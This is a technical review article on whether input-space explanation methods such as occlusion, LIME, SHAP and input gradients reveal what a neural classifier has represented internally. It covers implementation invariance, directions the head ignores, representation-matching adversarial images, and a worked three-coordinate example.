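# Whether input-space explanations show what a neural network has represented

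## Inputs, representations and predictions in a classifier

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a film review, to one class from a fixed list. Nobody can read the reason for its decision directly from its millions of weights, so researchers have built tools that produce input-space explanations, which explain a single prediction in terms of the input, with a heat map over the pixels or a score for each word. Many of these tools cover a patch of the image or delete a word, run the network again, and compare the new output with the original. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) calls such methods perturbation-based and defines them by this comparison.

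Because of how a classifier is built, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output can change a good deal while the output stays the same. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, which studied models that answer questions about images. Pasting text onto a picture could leave the answer unchanged yet, in the smallest model, shift the intermediate numbers almost as far as swapping in an unrelated picture would. An explanation that tracks only the answer would not show this shift.

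### Encoder, head and regions

Most classifiers have two parts. The encoder, which holds nearly all the layers, maps an input $x$ to a vector of activations $h(x)$. That vector is the input's representation, or embedding. (The word can refer to the activations at any chosen layer; here it means the last layer before the head unless the text names another.) The head, often a single linear layer, turns the representation into one score per class. In the notation of Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, the head has a weight vector $w_c$ and a bias $b_c$ for each class $c$, and the score is

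$$s_c(x) = \langle w_c, h(x)\rangle + b_c .$$

This score is the logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities that sum to one,

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}},$$

and the predicted label is the class with the largest logit. Logits and probabilities are not interchangeable. Only the differences between logits matter to softmax, so $p_c$ can rise merely because another class's score fell. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with the raw class scores for that reason when they generated images typical of a class.

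The head divides the space of representations into decision regions, one for each class it can predict. With a linear head, the boundary between classes $c$ and $k$ is the flat surface where $s_c = s_k$. The head's weights and biases determine this boundary, and its formula includes no training examples.

Where the training examples actually lie is a separate matter, and it takes a rule to turn a cloud of points into a region. One common rule uses class means. If $n_c$ training examples carry the label $c$, the mean of their representations is

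$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{j\,:\,y_j = c} h(x_j),$$

where $y_j$ is the label of example $x_j$, and a representation belongs to the class region whose mean is nearest. Another rule finds the $k$ nearest training examples and takes a majority vote of their labels. The two can disagree. A class that forms two separate clumps has a mean somewhere between them, possibly where no example of it lies at all, and a vote among neighbours copes with that better. The vote also yields a graded measure, neighbour agreement: the share of those neighbours whose label equals the predicted class. If a network predicts "cat" and three of the ten nearest training examples are cats, neighbour agreement is 0.3.

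Decision regions and class regions sometimes coincide. Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks from three families of architecture on seven image datasets, and kept training after the error on the training set was almost zero. In this late phase, the representations of each class moved closer to their mean, the head's weight vectors lined up with the centred class means, and the head's choice converged on the class with the nearest mean. They called this pattern neural collapse. If the convergence were complete, every input would fall in the decision region and the nearest-mean region of the same class. But they observed a tendency during training, in image classifiers with balanced classes, so the regions may not coincide in a network that stopped training earlier.

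### How the main input-space methods work

Each method below explains a single number, $f(x)$, which may be a logit, a probability, or a value that is 1 if the network predicts the class and 0 if it does not. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the logit throughout. The choice of $f(x)$ determines what an explanation can show.

Occlusion is the most direct of the methods. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image and recorded the classifier's response at each position. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, write the score for patch $i$ as

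$$R_i = f(x) - f\big(x \odot (1 - m_i)\big),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A large $R_i$ means that covering the patch lowered the output a lot. (A photograph with a grey square in it may also be unlike anything in the training data, which is a difficulty of its own.)

Zeiler and Fergus recorded more than the formula includes. For each position of the grey square, they mapped the probability of the correct class, the most probable label, and the activity of the feature map inside the network that had responded most strongly to the intact image. In a picture of a car, this feature map responded most to text on the bodywork, while the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. This was not a mismatch in the sense developed below, because one feature map is a small part of a representation and has no class region. But it shows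 that the same square can be used to measure either an internal quantity or the output, and *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) counts both kinds of measurement as input modification.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), removes many parts at once and fits a simple model to the results. For an image, the procedure first groups similar neighbouring pixels into patches. It then greys out random sets of patches, runs the network on each altered image $z$, and describes that image by a string $z'$ of ones and zeros, one per patch, for present or absent. Finally it fits a linear function $g(z') = w \cdot z'$ by minimising

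$$\sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2},$$

with a cap on the number of non-zero weights so that a person can read the answer. The factor $\pi_x$ makes alterations close to the original count for more. $D$ is a distance between inputs, such as cosine distance between texts. The representation appears nowhere in the procedure.

SHAP borrows from the theory of cooperative games, in which the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the $M$ features as the players and the output as the payoff:

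$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

$N$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the expected output given only the features in $S$. The bracket is the change in expected output from adding feature $i$ to $S$, and the fraction weights these changes so that their sum is the average over every order in which the features could be added. The scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output. Lundberg and Lee proved that, once $v$ is fixed, no other additive scoring satisfies this requirement along with a condition on absent features and one on consistency between models. The number of subsets doubles with each additional feature, so their Kernel SHAP method samples some of them and fits a weighted regression much like LIME's.

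The proof does not specify what value should replace an absent feature. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $f = x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). If absent features are set to zero, each feature receives half the credit. If they instead take their values from the point (1, 0), the second feature receives all of it.

Input gradients require no altered copy. Simonyan and colleagues approximate the logit near an image $x_0$ by a linear function and read off its slope,

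$$\left.\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0} = J(x_0)^\top w_c ,$$

where $J$ holds the derivatives of the representation with respect to the pixels. The size of each entry becomes the pixel's score. The right-hand side, which is the chain rule applied to a linear head, makes a limitation plain: a pixel's effect on the representation counts only to the extent that it lies along $w_c$. A predicted label would be useless as $f$ here, since its slope is zero everywhere except on the boundary.

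### Analysing the representation and the boundary

An embedding analysis works with $h(x)$ itself. It measures how far a representation lies from the class means, identifies the training examples around it, or measures how far it moved when the input changed. A raw distance has no natural scale, so Wani and colleagues compare how far an alteration moves an image's representation with the distances between that representation and those of randomly chosen images. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) compares, at every layer, the shift from alterations that changed a model's answer with the shift from alterations that did not.

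A decision-boundary analysis measures how close the representation is to the edge of its decision region. For a linear head, the distance to the boundary with class $k$ is $(s_c - s_k)/\lVert w_c - w_k\rVert$. A proxy that takes less computation is the gap between the two largest probabilities, which Liu, Li and colleagues use in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) to pick out inputs whose label a small disturbance might flip. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) frames the same problem for language models as how much the final hidden state can be disturbed before the next-word probabilities change unacceptably. All of these quantities locate a representation relative to the head and give no information about where the training examples are.

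### Two senses of "faithful"

Researchers usually judge an explanation by its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning behind a prediction, and they distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Researchers can't observe this reasoning directly, and Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of faithfulness relied on unstated assumptions. These included that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, and that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Jacovi and Goldberg state these assumptions without endorsing them. If both were true, evidence from outputs would be enough to judge faithfulness. But two networks can compute the same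 function in different ways internally, and Wani and colleagues' models gave the same answer from quite different internal states.

Later papers differ on what faithfulness means and how to test it. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) objects that existing tests for explanations written in prose look only at a model's output behaviour, and so measure whether its outputs are consistent with one another. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) accepts a behavioural standard, under which a faithful explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, and cites LIME and SHAP as precedents. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the available proxies may capture different aspects of it.

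An explanation is faithful to the output if it correctly describes how the prediction depends on the input, and faithful to the representation if it correctly describes how the internal representation depends on the input. LIME is meant to explain only the output. Ribeiro and colleagues claimed only that it matches the model's behaviour near the instance, so leaving out the representation is hardly a defect. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) describes a method for explaining the representation without a class score. The method replaces $f$ with the inner product $\langle h(x), h(\tilde{x})\rangle$ between the representations of the original input $x$ and an altered input $\tilde{x}$, then applies an ordinary scoring method such as SHAP.

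Whether the difference matters for a given alteration depends on whether the label changes and whether the class region changes. Suppose the original input lies in the class region that matches its label. If neither changes, a label-based explanation that shows no effect is right about both. If both change, the new label is a fair sign of the change in the representation. If only the label changes, the explanation shows a large effect even though the representation still lies on the original class's side. If only the class region changes, the explanation shows no effect. The literature has no settled name for the last two cases, which can both be called "prediction-representation mismatch".

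### A worked example

An example network has two classes, A and B, and represents each input as three numbers $(z_1, z_2, z_3)$. The class means are (4, 0, 0) for A and (0, 4, 6) for B. The logits are $2z_1$ for A and $z_2$ for B, so the head classifies both means correctly and gives $z_3$ no weight. A representation falls in the region of the class whose mean is nearest. The clean input has the representation (4, 1, 0), and four possible alterations of this input produce the four combinations.

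| Representation | Logits (A, B) | Predicted class | Distance to A's mean | Distance to B's mean | Class region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0), clean | 8, 1 | A | 1.00 | 7.81 | A |
| (2, 3, 0) | 4, 3 | A | 3.61 | 6.40 | A |
| (2, 3, 3) | 4, 3 | A | 4.69 | 3.74 | B |
| (1, 3, 0) | 2, 3 | B | 4.24 | 6.16 | A |
| (1, 3, 3) | 2, 3 | B | 5.20 | 3.32 | B |

Suppose covering one patch of the image moves the representation to (2, 3, 3). The network still predicts A, with a probability of 0.73, so occlusion based on the label gives the patch a score of 1 − 1 = 0. LIME and SHAP can also give every patch a score of 0 when they use labels. If no combination of covered patches changes the prediction, $f$ always equals 1. Every difference in SHAP's formula is then 0, and LIME's linear fit, if it includes a constant term, can match $f$ with all its other weights at 0.

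Occluding the patch lowers A's logit from 8 to 4 and its probability from 0.999 to 0.73, so score-based occlusion gives the patch a score of 4 or about 0.27. These scores are faithful to the output, because the patch did support the prediction of A. But if occluding the patch had moved the representation to (2, 3, 0), both scores would have been the same and the representation would have stayed in A's region. No calculation on the outputs can distinguish these two cases. Input gradients have the same limitation, because a pixel that affects only $z_3$ changes neither logit.

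The two cases differ in their distances to the class means, but not in their distance to the decision boundary, which shrinks from 3.13 to 0.45 in both. This drop is a useful sign that the prediction has become fragile, but it doesn't show which class's examples are nearer. Crabbé and van der Schaar's inner product also falls from 17 to 11 in both cases, because the clean input has $z_3 = 0$ and movement along that coordinate adds nothing to the product.

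At 3.74 from B's mean, the altered input is much farther from B than the clean input was from A. It lies between the classes, nearer to B. Which class is nearer can also depend on the coordinates used to measure distance. If distance is measured only in $z_1$ and $z_2$, the coordinates the head uses, (2, 3, 3) is still nearer to B, but (2, 3, 0) is now nearer to B too, at 2.24 from B's mean and 3.61 from A's.

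## What theory says outputs can reveal about representations

In the worked example, no calculation on the outputs could distinguish the representation (2, 3, 3) from (2, 3, 0). The same limit applies to neural networks in general, and it follows from a property that many designers of explanation methods aim for.

### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call two networks functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input. An explanation method satisfies implementation invariance if it always gives functionally equivalent networks the same scores. They argue that attribution means assigning credit for the output to the input features, and that this definition doesn't involve how the network computes the output. They also don't want explanations to depend on which set of weights training happens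 to reach. A network with more parameters than it needs can compute the same function with several sets of weights, and the random starting point may determine which set it ends up with.

Occlusion, LIME, SHAP and input gradients all have this property because they use only the values or slopes of $f$. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, has it too. This method adds up the gradients of the output along a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input.

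Suppose two networks compute the same function, but a certain altered image falls in class A's region in one network and in class B's region in the other. A method with the property returns the same explanation for both if it runs with the same settings. (*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) states this condition explicitly for its own method; for LIME it would mean using the same random masks.) The explanation therefore can't show which class region the image falls in. Both networks also predict the same class for this image, so at least one of them has a prediction-representation mismatch, but the explanation can't show which. Sampling more masks won't help, because it only yields more values of the same function.

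This argument holds only if the two networks agree on every input, including photographs with grey squares in them. Two networks that agree on a whole test set may still respond differently to such photographs and so receive different explanations. The argument also shows only that mismatches are possible, not how often they occur. If training usually pushed class regions and decision regions together, as in neural collapse, outputs would be a decent guide to representations in practice.

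Some methods fall outside the argument because they read internal layers. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards, dividing it at each layer among the neurons that contributed to it. DeepLIFT does something similar with differences from a reference input. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of a chosen layer and weights them by the gradient of the class score. Methods that perturb activations directly are outside it too. Sundararajan and colleagues show the effect with two tiny networks,

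$$F = r\big(r(x_1) - 1 - r(x_2)\big), \qquad G = r\big(r(x_1 - 1) - r(x_2)\big),$$

where $r(t) = \max(t, 0)$. These are equal for every input. At (3, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline, integrated gradients gives the two features 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks. DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for $F$ but 2 and −1 for $G$. The hidden layers do differ: inputs with $x_1 = 0.2$ and $x_1 = 0.8$ have different representations in $F$ and the same one in $G$.

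Sundararajan and colleagues count this as a fault in DeepLIFT and LRP. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) is more neutral and notes that one can also consider attribution methods that depend on the implementation. But a method that uses internal layers does not necessarily show what the network has represented. Grad-CAM and LRP both start from a class score. If the score does not depend on some feature map, Grad-CAM gives that map zero weight, and LRP passes no relevance through a connection whose weight is zero. In the worked example, neither method would attribute any of the score to $z_3$.

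### Directions that the head ignores

With a linear head, moving the representation by a vector $v$ changes the logits by $Wv$, where the rows of $W$ are the class weight vectors. No logit changes if $Wv = 0$, and no probability changes if all the entries of $Wv$ are equal, because the logits then shift by the same amount. For $C$ classes and $D$ coordinates, at least $D - C$ independent directions leave every logit unchanged, and at least $D - C + 1$ leave every probability unchanged. In a ten-class classifier with 512 coordinates, the representation can therefore move any distance along at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit.

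In the worked example, the ignored direction is $z_3$. Suppose that covering a patch moves the clean input from (4, 1, 0) to (4, 1, 6). The logits stay at 8 and 1, so occlusion gives the patch a score of zero whether it uses the label, the probability or the logit. But the representation is now closer to B's mean (a distance of 5) than to A's (6.08), which puts it in B's class region. Crabbé and van der Schaar's inner product stays at 17, so it doesn't detect the move either.

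If a network has more classes than representation coordinates, every direction in the representation may affect its logits. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) discusses ViT-B/16, an image transformer with 768 coordinates and 1,000 classes. Its full set of logits can determine the representation. But the largest probability is a single number, and small movements in 767 of the 768 dimensions leave it unchanged to a first approximation. This holds only locally, because the one direction that does change it varies from input to input.

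What the outputs reveal therefore depends on how many of them one records. *What do your logits know?* (2026) studied models that take both images and text, and tried to predict from the logits details irrelevant to the question asked, such as the number or colour of background objects. The two largest logits contained little of this information, but predictions from more of the top logits were in many cases well above chance. Input-space explanations usually discard this information because they explain only one number.

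### The choice of distance

At (4, 1, 6) the embedding analysis appears to find something that every input-space method misses. But suppose the last layer of the encoder now divides $z_3$ by 6. The head gives $z_3$ no weight, so no output changes for any input. B's mean becomes (0, 4, 1), A's stays at (4, 0, 0), and the altered input becomes (4, 1, 1). It is now 1.41 from A's mean and 5 from B's, so the mismatch has gone. Other inputs change sides as well:

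| Representation before rescaling | Predicted class | Distances to A, B before | Class region before | Distances to A, B after | Class region after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 6) | A | 6.08, 5.00 | B | 1.41, 5.00 | A |
| (2, 3, 3) | A | 4.69, 3.74 | B | 3.64, 2.29 | B |
| (2, 3, 0) | A | 3.61, 6.40 | A | 3.61, 2.45 | B |
| (1, 3, 0) | B | 4.24, 6.16 | A | 4.24, 1.73 | B |

Rescaling removes the mismatch at (4, 1, 6) and (1, 3, 0), creates one at (2, 3, 0), and leaves the one at (2, 3, 3) in place. The input-space methods therefore can't detect the mismatch at (4, 1, 6), and the embedding analysis detects it only relative to a distance that the network's behaviour doesn't determine.

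The freedom is wider than one ignored coordinate. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, multiplies the representation by any invertible matrix $D$ and the head's weights by its inverse:

$$h'(x) = D\,h(x), \qquad W' = W D^{-1}, \qquad W'h'(x) = W h(x).$$

Cain applied such a matrix to a small network trained on handwritten digits. Every prediction stayed the same, and no logit moved by more than about 0.000015. Cain also compared each input's ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity before and after applying the matrix. The two lists had a mean overlap of 0.72, calculated as shared members divided by all distinct members of both lists. A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, gave almost the same figure. Cain describes this as roughly 28% of neighbours changing, but two lists of ten with an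 overlap of 0.72 share about 8.4 members, so the figure is nearer 16%. These measurements count changed neighbours regardless of label, so they don't show how much neighbour agreement would change.

Cain recommends using either quantities that invertible matrices don't change or coordinates that the analyst has chosen explicitly. One option is to whiten the representations, transforming them so that they have equal variance in every direction and no correlations. Applying an invertible matrix beforehand then doesn't affect the distances between them. This makes the answer reproducible but not the only right one, because whitening gives a direction with almost no variation as much influence as one with a great deal.

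Training can also settle part of the question. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that cosine similarities can be arbitrary in some linear models, for the same reason as above. In response, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) attributes the problem to training objectives that leave the angles unconstrained, and argues that keeping every embedding at unit length during training removes the freedom to rescale. A distance used in the training objective is therefore better justified than one an analyst picked afterwards.

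### Networks that behave alike and represent differently

Rescaling a coordinate by hand shows only that a network with the same outputs and different class regions exists. It is harder to determine how much a network's weights can still vary once it has learned a task. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) answers this exactly for a two-layer linear network, $\hat{y} = W_2W_1x$, that learns by minimising squared error. The paper describes every pair of weight matrices that reaches the lowest possible error. The result holds for any data structure and training algorithm, provided that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers.

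If error is the only constraint on a network, its hidden representations can be almost anything. Braun and colleagues, for example, chose weights that arranged the training items' representations in the shape of an elephant. This freedom remains if the network must also be as resistant as possible to input noise, or have low error on new data.

Penalizing the size of the weights removes this ambiguity. So does penalizing the size of the hidden representations and output weights together, which is equivalent to making the network as robust as possible to noise in its weights. Under either penalty, the training data fix the inner product between every pair of training representations, so only rotations and reflections remain. These preserve distances, so nearest-mean regions would be well defined for the training examples. This is somewhat reassuring for embedding analysis, since penalties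 on weights are common in practice. However, the two penalties generally lead to different sets of inner products, and the theorems cover only linear networks at their minimum error.

For nonlinear networks, Braun and colleagues offer demonstrations instead of a full theory. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST handwritten digits, then altered its weights until the activations for 1,024 training images resembled a picture of two elephants. The predicted label of every training image stayed the same. They also made changes that preserve the whole input-output function exactly, such as adding hidden neurons with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, like $z_3$ in the worked example. With noise in the weights, test error rose faster in these expanded networks than in the originals. The demonstrations show which representations are compatible with a network's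 outputs, but Braun and colleagues edited these networks on purpose, and ordinary training may seldom produce anything like them. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) derives a similar result for a toy vision transformer, which can settle into three different internal regimes with identical classification logits.

Two separately trained networks will almost never compute exactly the same function, so *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose outputs are merely close. It considers models whose logits are inner products $\langle w_c, h(x)\rangle$, a family that includes many language models and classifiers. An earlier theorem shows that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their representations and head vectors span the whole space, then $h(x) = A\,h'(x)$ for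 some invertible matrix $A$. The spanning condition requires more classes than coordinates. GPT-2, with about 50,000 possible next tokens, has enough, but a ten-class classifier with 512 coordinates does not. Even where the theorem applies, $A$ can stretch the space, so two models with equal outputs can still differ in which class mean is nearest to an input's representation.

Near-equality of outputs guarantees much less. Nielsen and colleagues measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. They proved that for any positive bound, there are two models whose divergence is within that bound but whose representations are not related by any linear map. Their construction permutes the head vectors among the classes, moves the clusters of representations to match, and then lengthens the head vectors. As the length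 grew from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates the two sets of representations exactly, never rose above 0.001. The divergence fell because long head vectors give every class but the predicted one a probability near zero, and differences among probabilities that small barely affect it. Two models can therefore both have an arbitrarily small training loss and still have representations that are far from linearly related.

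Something similar happened in networks that they trained on CIFAR-10 with two-coordinate representations. The cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one training run, and between automobiles and horses in another. The two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, and their representations had a canonical correlation of 0.55. The divergence between their outputs was about 1.1, which is not close in the theorem's sense. Images with the same label still formed clusters in both runs. Swapping the positions of whole clusters makes two networks' representations dissimilar without putting any image in another class's region. Dissimilarity between networks is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem for mismatches within a single network.

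A follow-up found that logits constrain the representation more tightly than probabilities do. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, subtract the mean logit for each input and take the root mean square difference $d$ between two models' logit vectors. Under the same spanning condition, they prove that the canonical correlation is at least

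$$1 - \frac{d^2}{m\,\mu_m},$$

where $m$ is the number of coordinates and $\mu_m$ is the $m$-th largest eigenvalue of the logits' covariance matrix. They then trained student networks to imitate a teacher. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, students that matched the teacher's probabilities reached 48.0% accuracy and a correlation of 0.515 with the teacher's representations. Students that matched its logits by squared error reached 49.3% and 0.763. In a set of bird images, the probability-matching students classified species better than the logit-matching ones. But a linear classifier working from their representations could identify attributes such as crest colour only slightly more often than chance, about 3%, although the teacher's representations contained this information.

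*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that produce the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. Each hidden neuron's activations can be drawn as a picture in the same way. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing which ones would have offspring. Kumar and colleagues trained the other, which has the same architecture, by gradient descent to reproduce the first network's picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and particular neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry seems to appear only at the output. Changing a single weight in the bred network could widen the mouth, while changing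 one in the trained network distorted the picture incoherently.

They call what the trained network has a fractured entangled representation, in which separate mechanisms each handle part of one concept and unrelated concepts interfere with one another. The disorder persisted when they used a different set of coordinates and when they changed the weights along random directions. They present these results as an answer to the objection that rotating the neurons' coordinates would reveal an orderly structure. The evidence comes from a few pictures, and these networks have no classes, so they have no class regions. They acknowledge that the extension to large models is a hypothesis.

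### Adding one function to every logit

The word "output" can mean logits or probabilities, and implementation invariance has different consequences for each. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add an arbitrary function $g(x)$ of the input to all the logits at once:

$$\tilde{s}_c(x) = s_c(x) + g(x), \qquad \nabla_x \tilde{s}_c = \nabla_x s_c + \nabla_x g, \qquad \tilde{p}_c(x) = p_c(x).$$

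Adding the same input-dependent term to every logit leaves the probabilities and the gradient of the training loss unchanged, because softmax cancels the term. The logit gradients, however, can change arbitrarily. Two networks with the same probabilities can therefore receive completely different gradient maps if the method explains a logit.

In the worked example, let $g$ be $z_3$, so that the logits become $2z_1 + z_3$ and $z_2 + z_3$. Covering the patch moves the representation from (4, 1, 0) to (4, 1, 6), which now raises A's logit from 8 to 14. Occlusion therefore gives the patch a score of −6. This score implies that covering the patch strengthened the case for A, even though the representation moved towards B's mean and no probability changed. The explanation now responds to $z_3$, but it would respond just as strongly if $g$ measured something unrelated to either class. Real networks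 may contain such terms. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) found that changing an image's brightness shifted the logits of an adversarially robust network.

Logit gradients often highlight sensible parts of an image, which is puzzling if they can be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits of ordinary networks also act as a rough model of what images in each class look like. When they trained networks to strengthen this correspondence, the gradient maps became more structured and explained more. Weakening it had the opposite effect. On this view, a logit gradient partly describes which images are typical of a class, which differs from how the network chooses between classes. They recommend that pixel-deletion tests measure changes in probability or accuracy instead of logits. However, probabilities also depend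 on other classes' scores, which is why Simonyan and colleagues used raw scores. The difference between two logits avoids both problems, because $g$ cancels and the competing class is specified.

### When the ignored part matters

One reply is that an explanation of a decision need not describe things that don't affect it. Sundararajan and colleagues similarly say that attribution is meant to explain input-output behaviour, and they treat implementation details as unimportant. If a bank wants to know which entries on a form led a fixed network to refuse a loan, $z_3$ is irrelevant, and mentioning it would wrongly suggest that it influenced the decision. This reply is sufficient for questions about the decisions of a fixed encoder and head.

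The explanation alone isn't enough to support a conclusion about the representation. A score of zero at (4, 1, 6) means that covering the patch did not affect the prediction, but the network may still have represented the covered image differently from the original.

The reply also doesn't help when the representation has other uses, such as finding similar images or serving as input to a new head. In self-supervised learning, for example, engineers train an encoder without class labels, commonly with a temporary head that they later discard. *Understanding and Improving the Role of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) separated the encoder's features into a part that a linear temporary head used and a part that it did not use. The unused part was better for later classification than the head's output on every dataset tested except ImageNet, where it still did much better than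 chance. An explanation faithful to the temporary head's output would have left out information that the next head could use.

Further training can also give $z_3$ a non-zero weight after someone has computed the explanation. Inputs such as (4, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 6), which had identical outputs before, will then have different ones.

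## Controlled experiments with constructed inputs, networks and training data

Braun and colleagues gave networks strange representations by editing their weights. Someone who can't edit the weights can still choose the input. Researchers have long been able to construct images that look like one thing to a person but have almost the same representation in the network as an image of something else.

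### Images with another image's representation

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, start with a source image $x_s$ and a guide image $x_g$, usually of another class. They search for an image $x$ that stays close to the source in its pixels while its activations at a chosen layer $\ell$ come as close as possible to the guide's:

$$\min_x \lVert h_\ell(x) - h_\ell(x_g)\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x - x_s\rVert_\infty < \delta .$$

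The constraint limits the change in any colour value to at most $\delta$. In these experiments $\delta$ was usually 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is very hard to see. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that earlier attacks had targeted the softmax output or the logits.

Most of the experiments used CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, and its layer FC7, a vector of 4,096 activations that feeds the head. The measure of success was the distance from the new image to the guide divided by the distance from the source to the guide, so 1 means no progress and 0 a perfect match. These are the average ratios for a layer near the input (Conv2) and for FC7, in the trained network and in two untrained copies:

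| Layer | Pixel limit $\delta$ | Trained weights | Random orthogonal weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2 | 5 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Conv2 | 10 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Conv2 | 25 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| FC7 | 5 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| FC7 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| FC7 | 25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

At FC7, the standard limit of 10 was enough to remove 88% of the distance. The resulting representations also lay in populated parts of the space. In a test on 100 pairs, 71% of the constructed images had the same three nearest neighbours as their guide, and 95% shared at least two. Only 8% of the images stayed closer to their source than is typical for two images of the source's class.

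The predicted class followed the representation. On 100 random pairs, CaffeNet never gave the constructed image the source's label, and in 95% of cases it gave the guide's. In several other networks the second figure was between 97% and 100%. A linear head makes this almost inevitable, because

$$|s_c(x) - s_c(x_g)| = |\langle w_c,\, h(x) - h(x_g)\rangle| \le \lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert h(x) - h(x_g)\rVert .$$

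If the two representations are close enough, their logits are too close for the labels to differ. In the two-class worked example, if the guide is at B's mean, (0, 4, 6), it is 1.79 from the decision boundary and 7.81 from the clean input's representation. A ratio of 0.12 would reduce the second distance to 0.94. That is less than the distance to the boundary, so every representation that close to the guide has the label B.

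The representation and label of these images changed together, so the images are not prediction-representation mismatches, and an explanation based on the label would reflect the change. To construct a mismatch directly, one would minimise the representation's distance from B's mean while requiring the network to keep predicting A. In the worked example, the best such representation lies just on A's side of (1.6, 3.2, 6), 1.79 from B's mean and 7.21 from A's. Sabour and colleagues did not impose this requirement. Whether small changes to the pixels of a real image could produce such a representation is a separate question.

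The experiment still shows that closeness in pixels doesn't guarantee closeness in representation. Explanation methods may tempt people to assume that it does, since LIME, for example, gives more weight to altered copies that are close to the original input. It also isn't clear that training contributes much to this mismatch. With random orthogonal weights, the ratios at FC7 were practically the same as in the trained network, although an untrained network has learned no classes. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the architecture may be one cause.

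The match is also specific to one network. Other networks misclassified 54% of the images on average, but usually not with the guide's label. The method sometimes failed. On low-resolution images and handwritten characters, it often needed changes so large that traces of the guide were visible. On a CaffeNet fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles, it worked on the class scores but often not on FC7, perhaps because Euclidean distance at that layer was no longer useful after fine-tuning.

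CaffeNet is a museum piece by now, so the obvious worry is that the effect died with it. It didn't. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, did much the same with ImageBind, a model that places images, text and other kinds of data in one embedding space. Its image encoder has 630 million parameters and returns a vector of 1,024 numbers. They minimised

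$$L(x) = \tfrac12\,\lVert h(x) - h(x_g)\rVert^2$$

by gradient descent from the source image, with no explicit limit on the pixels. The search took between about 3,000 and 25,000 steps, depending on the step size. They plot the average pixel difference without stating a figure for it, but they had to multiply the differences by 50 to make them visible in print. The procedure worked on every image they tried, and also on other vision transformers such as BEiT and Swin.

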